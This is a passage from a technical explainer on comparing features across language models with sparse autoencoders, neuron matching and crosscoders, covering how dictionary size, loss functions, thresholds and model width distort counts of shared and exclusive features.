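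Counting concepts removes much of this dependence on the SAE, but the ratio still depends on which concepts are on the list. Protein domains, which are parts of a protein that often fold and function as a unit, make up 256 of the 476 concepts. The 3B model covers about three quarters of these domains, while the 8M model covers 20% or 28%, depending on the SAE. Of the other 220 concepts, the 3B model covers about 18% and the 8M model about 10%. Without domains, the ratio would have been below 2 with either SAE.

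The larger model's advantage doesn't depend on the pass mark of 0.5. Parsan and colleagues also compared the best F1 score for each concept, whether or not it passed. The 3B model scored higher on about 400 of the 476 concepts, and its scores were about 0.25 higher on average. In a test that doesn't involve counting latents, it was also better at predicting which distant amino acids touch each other in the folded protein, both with its original activations and with the SAE's reconstructions.

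The conditions still differed between the models, even with equal dictionary sizes. The 8M model has much narrower activations, so its dictionary has far more latents per dimension, and 100 active latents describe a narrow activation less sparsely than a wide one. A different setting might have suited the small model better. Parsan and colleagues also warn that their results may be sensitive to the random seed. They did not train with several seeds, but changing the SAE type moved the number of covered concepts by only 23 in the small model and not at all in the large one. The gap between the models was 138 or 161, depending on the SAE type.

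With these dictionaries, the larger model has a single latent for many more of the listed concepts. The small model may still represent the concepts for which it lacks a single latent, for example through several latents that each score below 0.5. A comparison of only two sizes also can't show whether coverage rises steadily or levels off between them.

### Pass rates calculated from weights

A third comparison uses no text. In *Beyond Activation Patterns* (later retitled *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*), Liu and Deng (2026) calculated from the models' weights how each latent's direction would affect later parts of the model. They used public dictionaries for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

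One of their tests concerns attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query. Liu and Deng computed a query **q**<sub>i</sub> and a key **k**<sub>i</sub> from each latent's direction, and from these the attention that latent *i* would give to latent *j*:

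$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}$$

Here *d*<sub>head</sub> is the number of dimensions in a query or key. A latent is a query specialist if the 10 latents it attends to most receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one head of the next layer. A latent is a key hub if the 10 latents that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average in at least one head.

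The percentages below are averages over all layers. The counts are the percentages multiplied by dictionary size.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | 16,384 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Query specialists | 39.54% | 53.82% | 9.75% |
| Query specialists per layer | about 6,480 | about 8,820 | about 3,190 |
| Key hubs | 2.90% | 6.15% | 0.85% |
| Key hubs per layer | about 480 | about 1,010 | about 280 |

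The rate of query specialists in Llama-3.1-8B is less than a fifth of the rate in Gemma-2-9B, although the models are similar in size. Liu and Deng suggest several explanations, three of which involve Llama's larger dictionary. They don't conclude that Llama represents less. Their figures can be used to check how much of the difference these explanations account for.

The first explanation, that a larger dictionary lowers the percentage, can account for a factor of 2 at most, because Llama's dictionaries are twice as large. The percentages differ by a factor of 5.5, and Llama still has 2.8 times fewer query specialists by count.

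Liu and Deng also point out that latents in a larger dictionary have more competitors for attention. Suppose 90.5% of a Llama latent's attention goes to its top 10 latents and 9.5% to the rest of the dictionary. If we removed half the others, their part would shrink to 4.75%, and the top 10 would receive 90.5 / 95.25, or 95%. Halving the dictionary would therefore have roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 95% to 90.5%. Liu and Deng report that 11.71% of Llama's latents pass at 90%, so less competition would raise the rate from 9.75% to less than 12%, assuming that the top 10 latents remain in the smaller dictionary.

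The third explanation is feature splitting. Liu and Deng imagine that a small dictionary represents a vector **x** with one latent, while a larger one splits it into two parts, α**x** and (1 − α)**x**. The first part's scores are α times the original scores, so both parts might fail the test. But this derivation omits the normalisation step in their actual test, which rescales every direction to a standard size, so **x** and α**x** get the same scores. Splitting can lower the scores only if the new latents point in different directions. For example, two latents at 45 degrees on either side of **x** would each keep about 71% of the score that comes from **x**.

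Dictionary size therefore seems to explain only part of the difference between Llama and Gemma. The experiment can't separate the other possible causes, which include the models themselves and how the SAEs were trained, since Google produced the Gemma dictionaries and a different group produced the Llama ones.

The two Gemma models provide a better test of size because their dictionaries have the same width. The larger model has more query specialists and more key hubs, but it also has 16 attention heads per layer, while the smaller one has 8. A latent has to pass in only one head, so latents in the larger model have twice as many chances. If the heads were independent and Gemma-2-2B had 16 of them, we would expect

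$$1 - (1 - 0.3954)^2 \approx 63\%, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.0290)^2 \approx 5.7\%$$

of its latents to pass the two tests. The actual rates in Gemma-2-9B are 53.82% and 6.15%. Heads aren't really independent, so these predictions are probably too high, but the number of heads could account for most or all of the larger model's advantage.

In another test, Liu and Deng classified about a quarter of the latents in each of the three models as semantic, meaning that they promote a group of closely related output tokens, such as "http" and "HTTPS". The method makes similar percentages likely, so they are weak evidence that the proportion is the same in every model. A semantic latent has to meet three criteria, and Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the same model. At that layer, half of the latents meet each criterion by definition. The resulting cut-offs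 differ greatly between models. For example, the required similarity between promoted tokens is 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.09 in Llama.

The total also depends heavily on the choice of percentile. In Gemma-2-2B, moving all three cut-offs from the 25th percentile of strictness to the 75th reduces the share of semantic latents from about 50% to 10%. Liu and Deng mainly use the percentages to compare layers within a model, and the pattern across layers is much more stable. Comparing totals between models would need one fixed set of cut-offs.

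### Neurons across model sizes

Studies of individual neurons don't require choosing a dictionary size, because the model's design fixes the number of neurons. In an early example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a small number of neurons. If a probe that uses only one neuron can recognise French text, for example, the model has a neuron that closely tracks French.

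On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, but individual properties followed different patterns. Some had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Others had one neuron in a small model and several more specific ones in a larger model. Some changed little with size or showed no clear trend.

These results make feature splitting harder to interpret, because a larger model can itself divide a property among more specific neurons. If a large model's dictionary has ten latents for a subject and a small model's has one, the cause could be the dictionary, the model or both.

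*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) measures how the number of Rosetta neurons changes over a much larger range of model sizes. Rosetta neurons are neurons with similar activations in independently trained models. For language, the paper uses Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

To find Rosetta neurons, they took two models of similar size from different families and ran both on the same 10 million or so tokens. They calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons formed a pair if each was the other's best match. For example, if neuron A's best match is B but B's best match is C, A and B are not a pair. Because a neuron can belong to only one pair, duplicate neurons at different layers can't both be paired with the same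 neuron in the other model.

Repeating this with larger and larger models gave a series of counts. Dravid and colleagues fitted them with a power law,

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where *R* is the number of Rosetta neurons and *x* is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, and the fits were very close (*R*² around 0.99).

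An exponent between 0 and 1 means that the number of Rosetta neurons rises while their share of all neurons falls. Dividing by *x* gives the share:

$$\frac{R}{x} = c\,x^{\alpha - 1}$$

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. The table shows what the power law implies over that range.

| Exponent α | Change in number of Rosetta neurons | Change in share of all neurons |
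|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times as many | 0.14 times as large |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times as many | 0.21 times as large |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times as many | 0.31 times as large |

If 4,000 of a small model's 40,000 neurons were Rosetta neurons, and their number grew as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 41,800 of them. Their share would fall from 10% to 2.1%. The same data could therefore be reported as showing that larger models have more in common, based on the count, or less in common, based on the share.

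The evidence for this trend is stronger than for the others. It covers many model sizes and several families, so it doesn't depend on one unusual model. Dravid and colleagues also found exponents in the same range for vision models, and the trend persisted when they required neurons to match across more than two families. When they applied the method to untrained networks, they found few matches and no consistent increase with size, so the increase in trained models is not just a result of having more neurons to compare.

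However, the number of Rosetta neurons is a poor estimate of how many properties a model represents. A neuron counts only if a second model has a similar one, so the count describes a pair of models rather than either model alone. The count also leaves out most properties that share neurons through superposition, because different models are likely to mix them in different ways.

The falling share could even reflect a growing number of represented properties. Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which properties compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important properties get their own neurons, which other models are likely to reproduce, and the rest share neurons. As the network grows, more properties get their own neurons, but the number that share neurons grows faster. Dravid and colleagues assume that the total number of properties grows at least in proportion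 to the number of neurons, so under their explanation the falling share can't be evidence that larger models represent fewer properties per neuron.

The explanation also predicts that Rosetta neurons should become more selective in larger models, each responding to a narrower range of inputs, while other neurons remain mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this in language and vision models. In larger language models, more of the Rosetta neurons also specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics. The count would not show these changes.

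### Controls in each comparison

| Comparison | Model families | Dictionary size | Other checks | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ScopeSAE*, 0.5B to 8B | Qwen and Llama | 7,168 to 32,768 | Seeds, training text and layers, in one model | More strongly active latents when the dictionary grows with the model |
| Parsan and colleagues, 8M and 3B | ESM2 only | Equal | Two SAE types; best score for each concept | Single latents for more of the listed concepts in the larger model |
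| Liu and Deng, Gemma 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 only | Equal | Several thresholds | No clear effect of size, because the number of attention heads also changes |
| Liu and Deng, Gemma 9B and Llama 8B | Different | 16,384 and 32,768 | Several thresholds | A difference between the dictionaries that their size only partly explains |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 70M to 6.9B | Pythia only | Not needed | Seven sizes | Different changes with size for different properties |
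| Dravid and colleagues, 100M to 30B | Four language families, in pairs | Not needed | Many sizes; untrained networks | More matched neurons, but a smaller share of all neurons |

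## Can features be matched between models instead of counted?

Two models can have the same number of significant latents for a subject and still represent different things, so researchers have to compare the latents themselves. The two main methods are to train a separate SAE on each model and pair latents that fire on the same text, or to train one dictionary on both models and check which latents each model uses. Both methods affect how many latents seem to belong to only one model.

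### Pairing latents by their activations

Researchers can't directly compare directions from separately trained models. The models often differ in width, and even models of equal width can store the same property along different directions. But researchers can run the same text through both models and correlate the latents' activations. If latent *i* in model A has activation *a*<sub>it</sub> on token *t*, and latent *j* in model B has activation *b*<sub>jt</sub>, the correlation is

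$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)(b_{jt}-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{it}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{jt}-\bar b_j)^2}}$$

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in the smaller model with its most correlated latent in the larger one. In the revised version of the paper, they mainly compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with each other. The method works only for models that split text into the same tokens.

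They then tested whether the paired latents have a similar arrangement in both models, using two measures computed from the decoder directions:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two latents within each model, then correlates the ranks of the distances. If three latents are 1, 4 and 5 apart in one model and 2, 6 and 7 apart in the other, the ranks agree and the score is 1.
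- Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each set, then finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best between the models. The score is the average of these correlations.

Neither score changes if one model's space is rotated. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues scored the same latents paired at random. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The arrangements are much more alike than chance would produce, but the distances between latents agree only weakly. Middle layers generally had the highest scores.

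Groups of latents for particular subjects also matched. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for random pairs, and 228 latents for time scored 0.59, compared with 0.05. Random scores are higher for smaller groups, so each group needs its own baseline. Between the two generations of Gemma, 21 latents for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, but chance could explain that difference (*p* = 0.07).

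### Latents with no partner

Every latent has a most correlated latent in the other model, even if the correlation is weak. Lan and colleagues therefore removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs that had none of their five most activating tokens in common. They also removed pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Usually 10% to 30% of the pairs remained, typically about 20%.

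The similarity scores describe only these pairs. If 20% remained in the comparison of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the score of 0.70 would apply to about 3,300 of the smaller model's 16,384 latents and leave out the other 13,100.

A latent could lack a partner because the other model doesn't represent the property, or because the other dictionary missed it or divided it differently. If the smaller model's dictionary had a latent for each of the seven days of the week and the larger model's had one latent for all of them, all seven could match that one latent, and the filter would remove them. The sample may also be too small. The Gemma comparisons used 22,500 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice, too rarely for a reliable correlation.

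The share of pairs that remained also depended heavily on how well the SAEs were trained. With public Pythia SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs remained. With SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did. They also used SAEs trained on 100 million tokens for another baseline, which compared Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights were mostly random. The scores were very low and about 1% of pairs remained, which is more fairly compared with the 2% to 4% than with the 20% to 30%.

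Lan and colleagues also varied dictionary size, comparing 16,000 latents for Pythia-70M with 24,000 for Pythia-160M, and 32,000 with 49,000. They found no noticeable trend in the similarity scores. The scores measure how the surviving pairs are arranged, not how many latents a property has, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of dictionary size on feature counts. These comparisons used the less thoroughly trained SAEs, and Lan and colleagues did not check for feature splitting or absorption.

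### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, so researchers don't have to pair latents afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model made from it by further training (fine-tuning). The encoder combines the two models' activations, *h*<sup>base</sup> and *h*<sup>chat</sup>, into one activation for each latent:

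$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\mathrm{base}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{base}} + e_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot h^{\mathrm{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction should have a length near zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by their relative decoder norm:

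$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that only the chat model uses the latent, a value of 0 means that only the base model does, and a value of 0.5 means that the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues classified latents as shared if their value was between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it was 0.9 or above, and base-only if it was 0.1 or below. A chat-only latent can therefore still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

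### How the loss can make shared features look exclusive

The original crosscoders used an L1 penalty, the same kind of activity penalty as in a standard SAE. It adds

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

to the loss. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a feature of both models look exclusive to the chat model.

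In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1, and its feature has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With a squared reconstruction error and a λ of 0.8, the best length *x* for the base direction minimises (0.4 − *x*)² + 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 0. The best length for the chat direction is 0.6. The relative norm is therefore 1, so the latent looks chat-only. The feature's true lengths would give a relative norm of 0.8, which is too low for a chat-only latent.

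In latent decoupling, two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. If a shared latent fires at strength 3 and both its directions have length 1, the penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) × λ = 6λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that both fire at strength 3 produce the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, 3λ + 3λ, so the crosscoder's loss is the same in both cases.

Minder and colleagues found evidence of decoupling in an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, the two directions had a similarity above 0.9. The latents in about 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so those pairs were not simple duplicates. The two models may represent a property in the same way but use that representation on different text.

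### Checking exclusive latents with latent scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent really is absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They calculate how much of the latent's chat direction best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_t)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x_t) \right\rVert^2$$

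They then calculate β<sup>chat</sup> in the same way and divide:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on 100 tokens and its direction has length 1. The chat model represents the concept at strength 2 on all 100 tokens, and the base model does so on 80 of them. Then β<sup>chat</sup> is 2, β<sup>base</sup> is 1.6 and the ratio is 0.8, so the latent is mostly shared even if its base direction has length 0.

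Computing separate ratios for the base model's reconstruction and the reconstruction error can identify the cause. A high ratio for the reconstruction suggests decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept. If the ratio is high for the error, that suggests shrinkage, because the concept is in the base model's activations but missing from the reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. BatchTopK should also reduce decoupling, because replacing a shared latent with two exclusive ones uses two places in the limit instead of one. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained both crosscoders on layer 13, with about 100 active latents per token. In the table, a chat-only latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. The last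 column counts latents with low ratios for both the reconstruction and the error, and can include latents with a relative norm below 0.9.

| Model and training method | Chat-only latents | False | Both ratios below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 |
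| Llama 3.1 8B, L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 |

In Gemma, the L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK one, but only a twenty-third as many that meet the strict test in the last column. The number of chat-only latents therefore depends partly on the training objective. It also depends on the dictionary and the training text. A different group trained another L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, and 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder above. Minder and colleagues suggest that the smaller dictionary and the lack of chat formatting in the training text could explain the lower share.

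The objective also affects comparisons between model sizes. From the 1B to the 8B Llama model, the number of chat-only latents rises by a factor of 1.3 with L1 and 5.7 with BatchTopK. Under the strict test, it rises by a factor of 9.8 with L1 and 2.8 with BatchTopK. The larger model's crosscoders also used about twice as many active latents per token, so none of these factors isolates the effect of model size.

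The two Gemma crosscoders captured similar amounts of information about the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues added each crosscoder's chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With all the latents included, either crosscoder reduced the gap between these predictions and the chat model's own by 59% over full responses and by 78% near the start.

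They also tested whether the latents with the highest relative norms matter most, using the top 3,176 from each crosscoder. With BatchTopK, the upper half of these latents reduced the gap near the start by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. With L1, the upper half did no better than the lower half. The relative norm therefore helps identify which latents matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 one.

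### The opposite bias

BatchTopK can also favour shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The shared latent reduces the total loss by 1.2, so training favours it when the number of active latents is limited. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then had more chat-only latents, but more of them showed decoupling, so the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

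Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct this bias in comparisons between models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A (*I*<sub>A</sub>), latents for model B (*I*<sub>B</sub>) and shared latents (*I*<sub>S</sub>). It reconstructs each model from its own latents and the shared ones:

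$$\hat h^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model. Standard crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The DFC reduced this delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually had more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. They consider this acceptable for a safety audit because researchers can check false positives later, but not features that the method missed.

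Researchers choose the size of each part, so the number of latents assigned to one model can't be evidence of how many exclusive features that model has. The size also affects which features appear. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, DFCs with a 5% exclusive part had a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower latents for topics such as the status of Taiwan. DFCs with a 1% or 3% exclusive part still had the broad latent but lacked some of the narrower ones. A standard crosscoder had only one version of the broad latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

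### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Exclusive counts are hard to interpret when the models were trained separately, as a comparison of two small models shows. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Both models had five layers and the same number of active parameters, and both were trained on about 1 billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

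A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had near-zero similarity. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. But low similarity is weak evidence for that conclusion, because separately trained models can represent the same property along unrelated directions.

They then designated some latents as shared, requiring them to have the same direction in both models and giving them a lower sparsity penalty. Earlier work on fine-tuned models had set this penalty at 0.1 to 0.2 times that of other latents, but those values gave poor reconstructions here, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Combined with BatchTopK, this gave 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

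These totals depend on the cut-offs. Chaudhari and colleagues classed a latent as exclusive if its relative norm was below 0.3 or above 0.7, so a latent could count as exclusive to one model even if its direction in the other was almost 60% as long. With Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, the limit is 20%. The relative norms also did not fall into three clear groups, so moving the cut-offs could change the totals considerably.

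Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. But its exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's exclusive latents fired less often. We would usually expect specialised latents to fire less often, so this evidence doesn't clearly support their conclusion.

### Correcting for model width

When two models have different widths, the relative norm can be biased towards the wider one. Suppose researchers rescale both models' activations so that each dimension has a variance of 1. The average squared length of an activation then equals the number of dimensions, *D*. If a feature accounts for the same share of the variance in both models, its contribution is longer in the wider model by a factor of √(*D*<sub>wide</sub>/*D*<sub>narrow</sub>). The latent's activation is the same for both models, so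 its decoder direction must be longer in the wider model by the same factor.

The table shows the relative norm of such a latent, with 1 meaning exclusive to the wider model.

| Models | Dimensions | Relative norm before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2,304 and 3,584 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | 768 and 2,304 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the second row, an equally important latent would count as exclusive to Gemma with a cut-off of 0.7. To correct for this, researchers can divide the length of each direction by the square root of its model's width before calculating the relative norm:

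$$\tilde n_j^A = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\sqrt{D_A}}, \qquad \tilde n_j^B = \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert}{\sqrt{D_B}}$$

The squared reconstruction error also grows with width. In the second row, Gemma's activations have three times as much total variance as GPT-2's, so reconstructing Gemma accurately reduces the crosscoder's loss more. Dividing each model's squared error by its width gives the two models equal weight in training.

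Researchers could instead rescale both models' activations to the same average length before training, which makes both corrections unnecessary. Also dividing by √*D* would bias the relative norm towards the narrower model.

### Testing whether a feature is missing

Unlike a count, matching can identify a particular feature that is present in one model and was not found in the other. Researchers can then examine the text that activates the corresponding latent, change its activation and look for the same feature in the other model.

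Latent scaling is one such check, but it works only when both models represent properties along similar directions, as a base model and its fine-tuned version often do. For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They used this map to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, then steered each model by adding its version of the direction to its activations as it generated text. They had a language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, then subtracted the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score.

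Exclusive latents from the DFC tended to score 5, the maximum, while many of those from a standard crosscoder scored 1. The CCP latent scored 5, and steering it in Qwen made answers either more or less favourable to the party. Steering Llama with the translated direction had almost no effect. The latent also appeared in every DFC trained, whatever the random seed or size of the exclusive part. However, most of the latents labelled exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so each one needs to be tested separately.

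A high exclusivity score can also mean that the translation failed. A map trained to minimise average error may be inaccurate for rare features, and a property represented by one direction in Qwen could be represented by several in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that Llama has no direct linear equivalent of the CCP direction, not that it lacks the concept.

A stronger test would search for the concept in Llama without relying on the crosscoder or the map. Researchers could label texts by whether they express the party's position, train classifiers on Llama's activations at several layers, and test the classifiers on texts about other topics. They would also need to check that the same search finds concepts of similar rarity that Llama is known to represent. If it finds those but not the CCP concept, there is good evidence that Llama lacks an easily readable representation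 of the CCP concept. If a classifier finds the concept, the difference may be in how the two models represent or use it.
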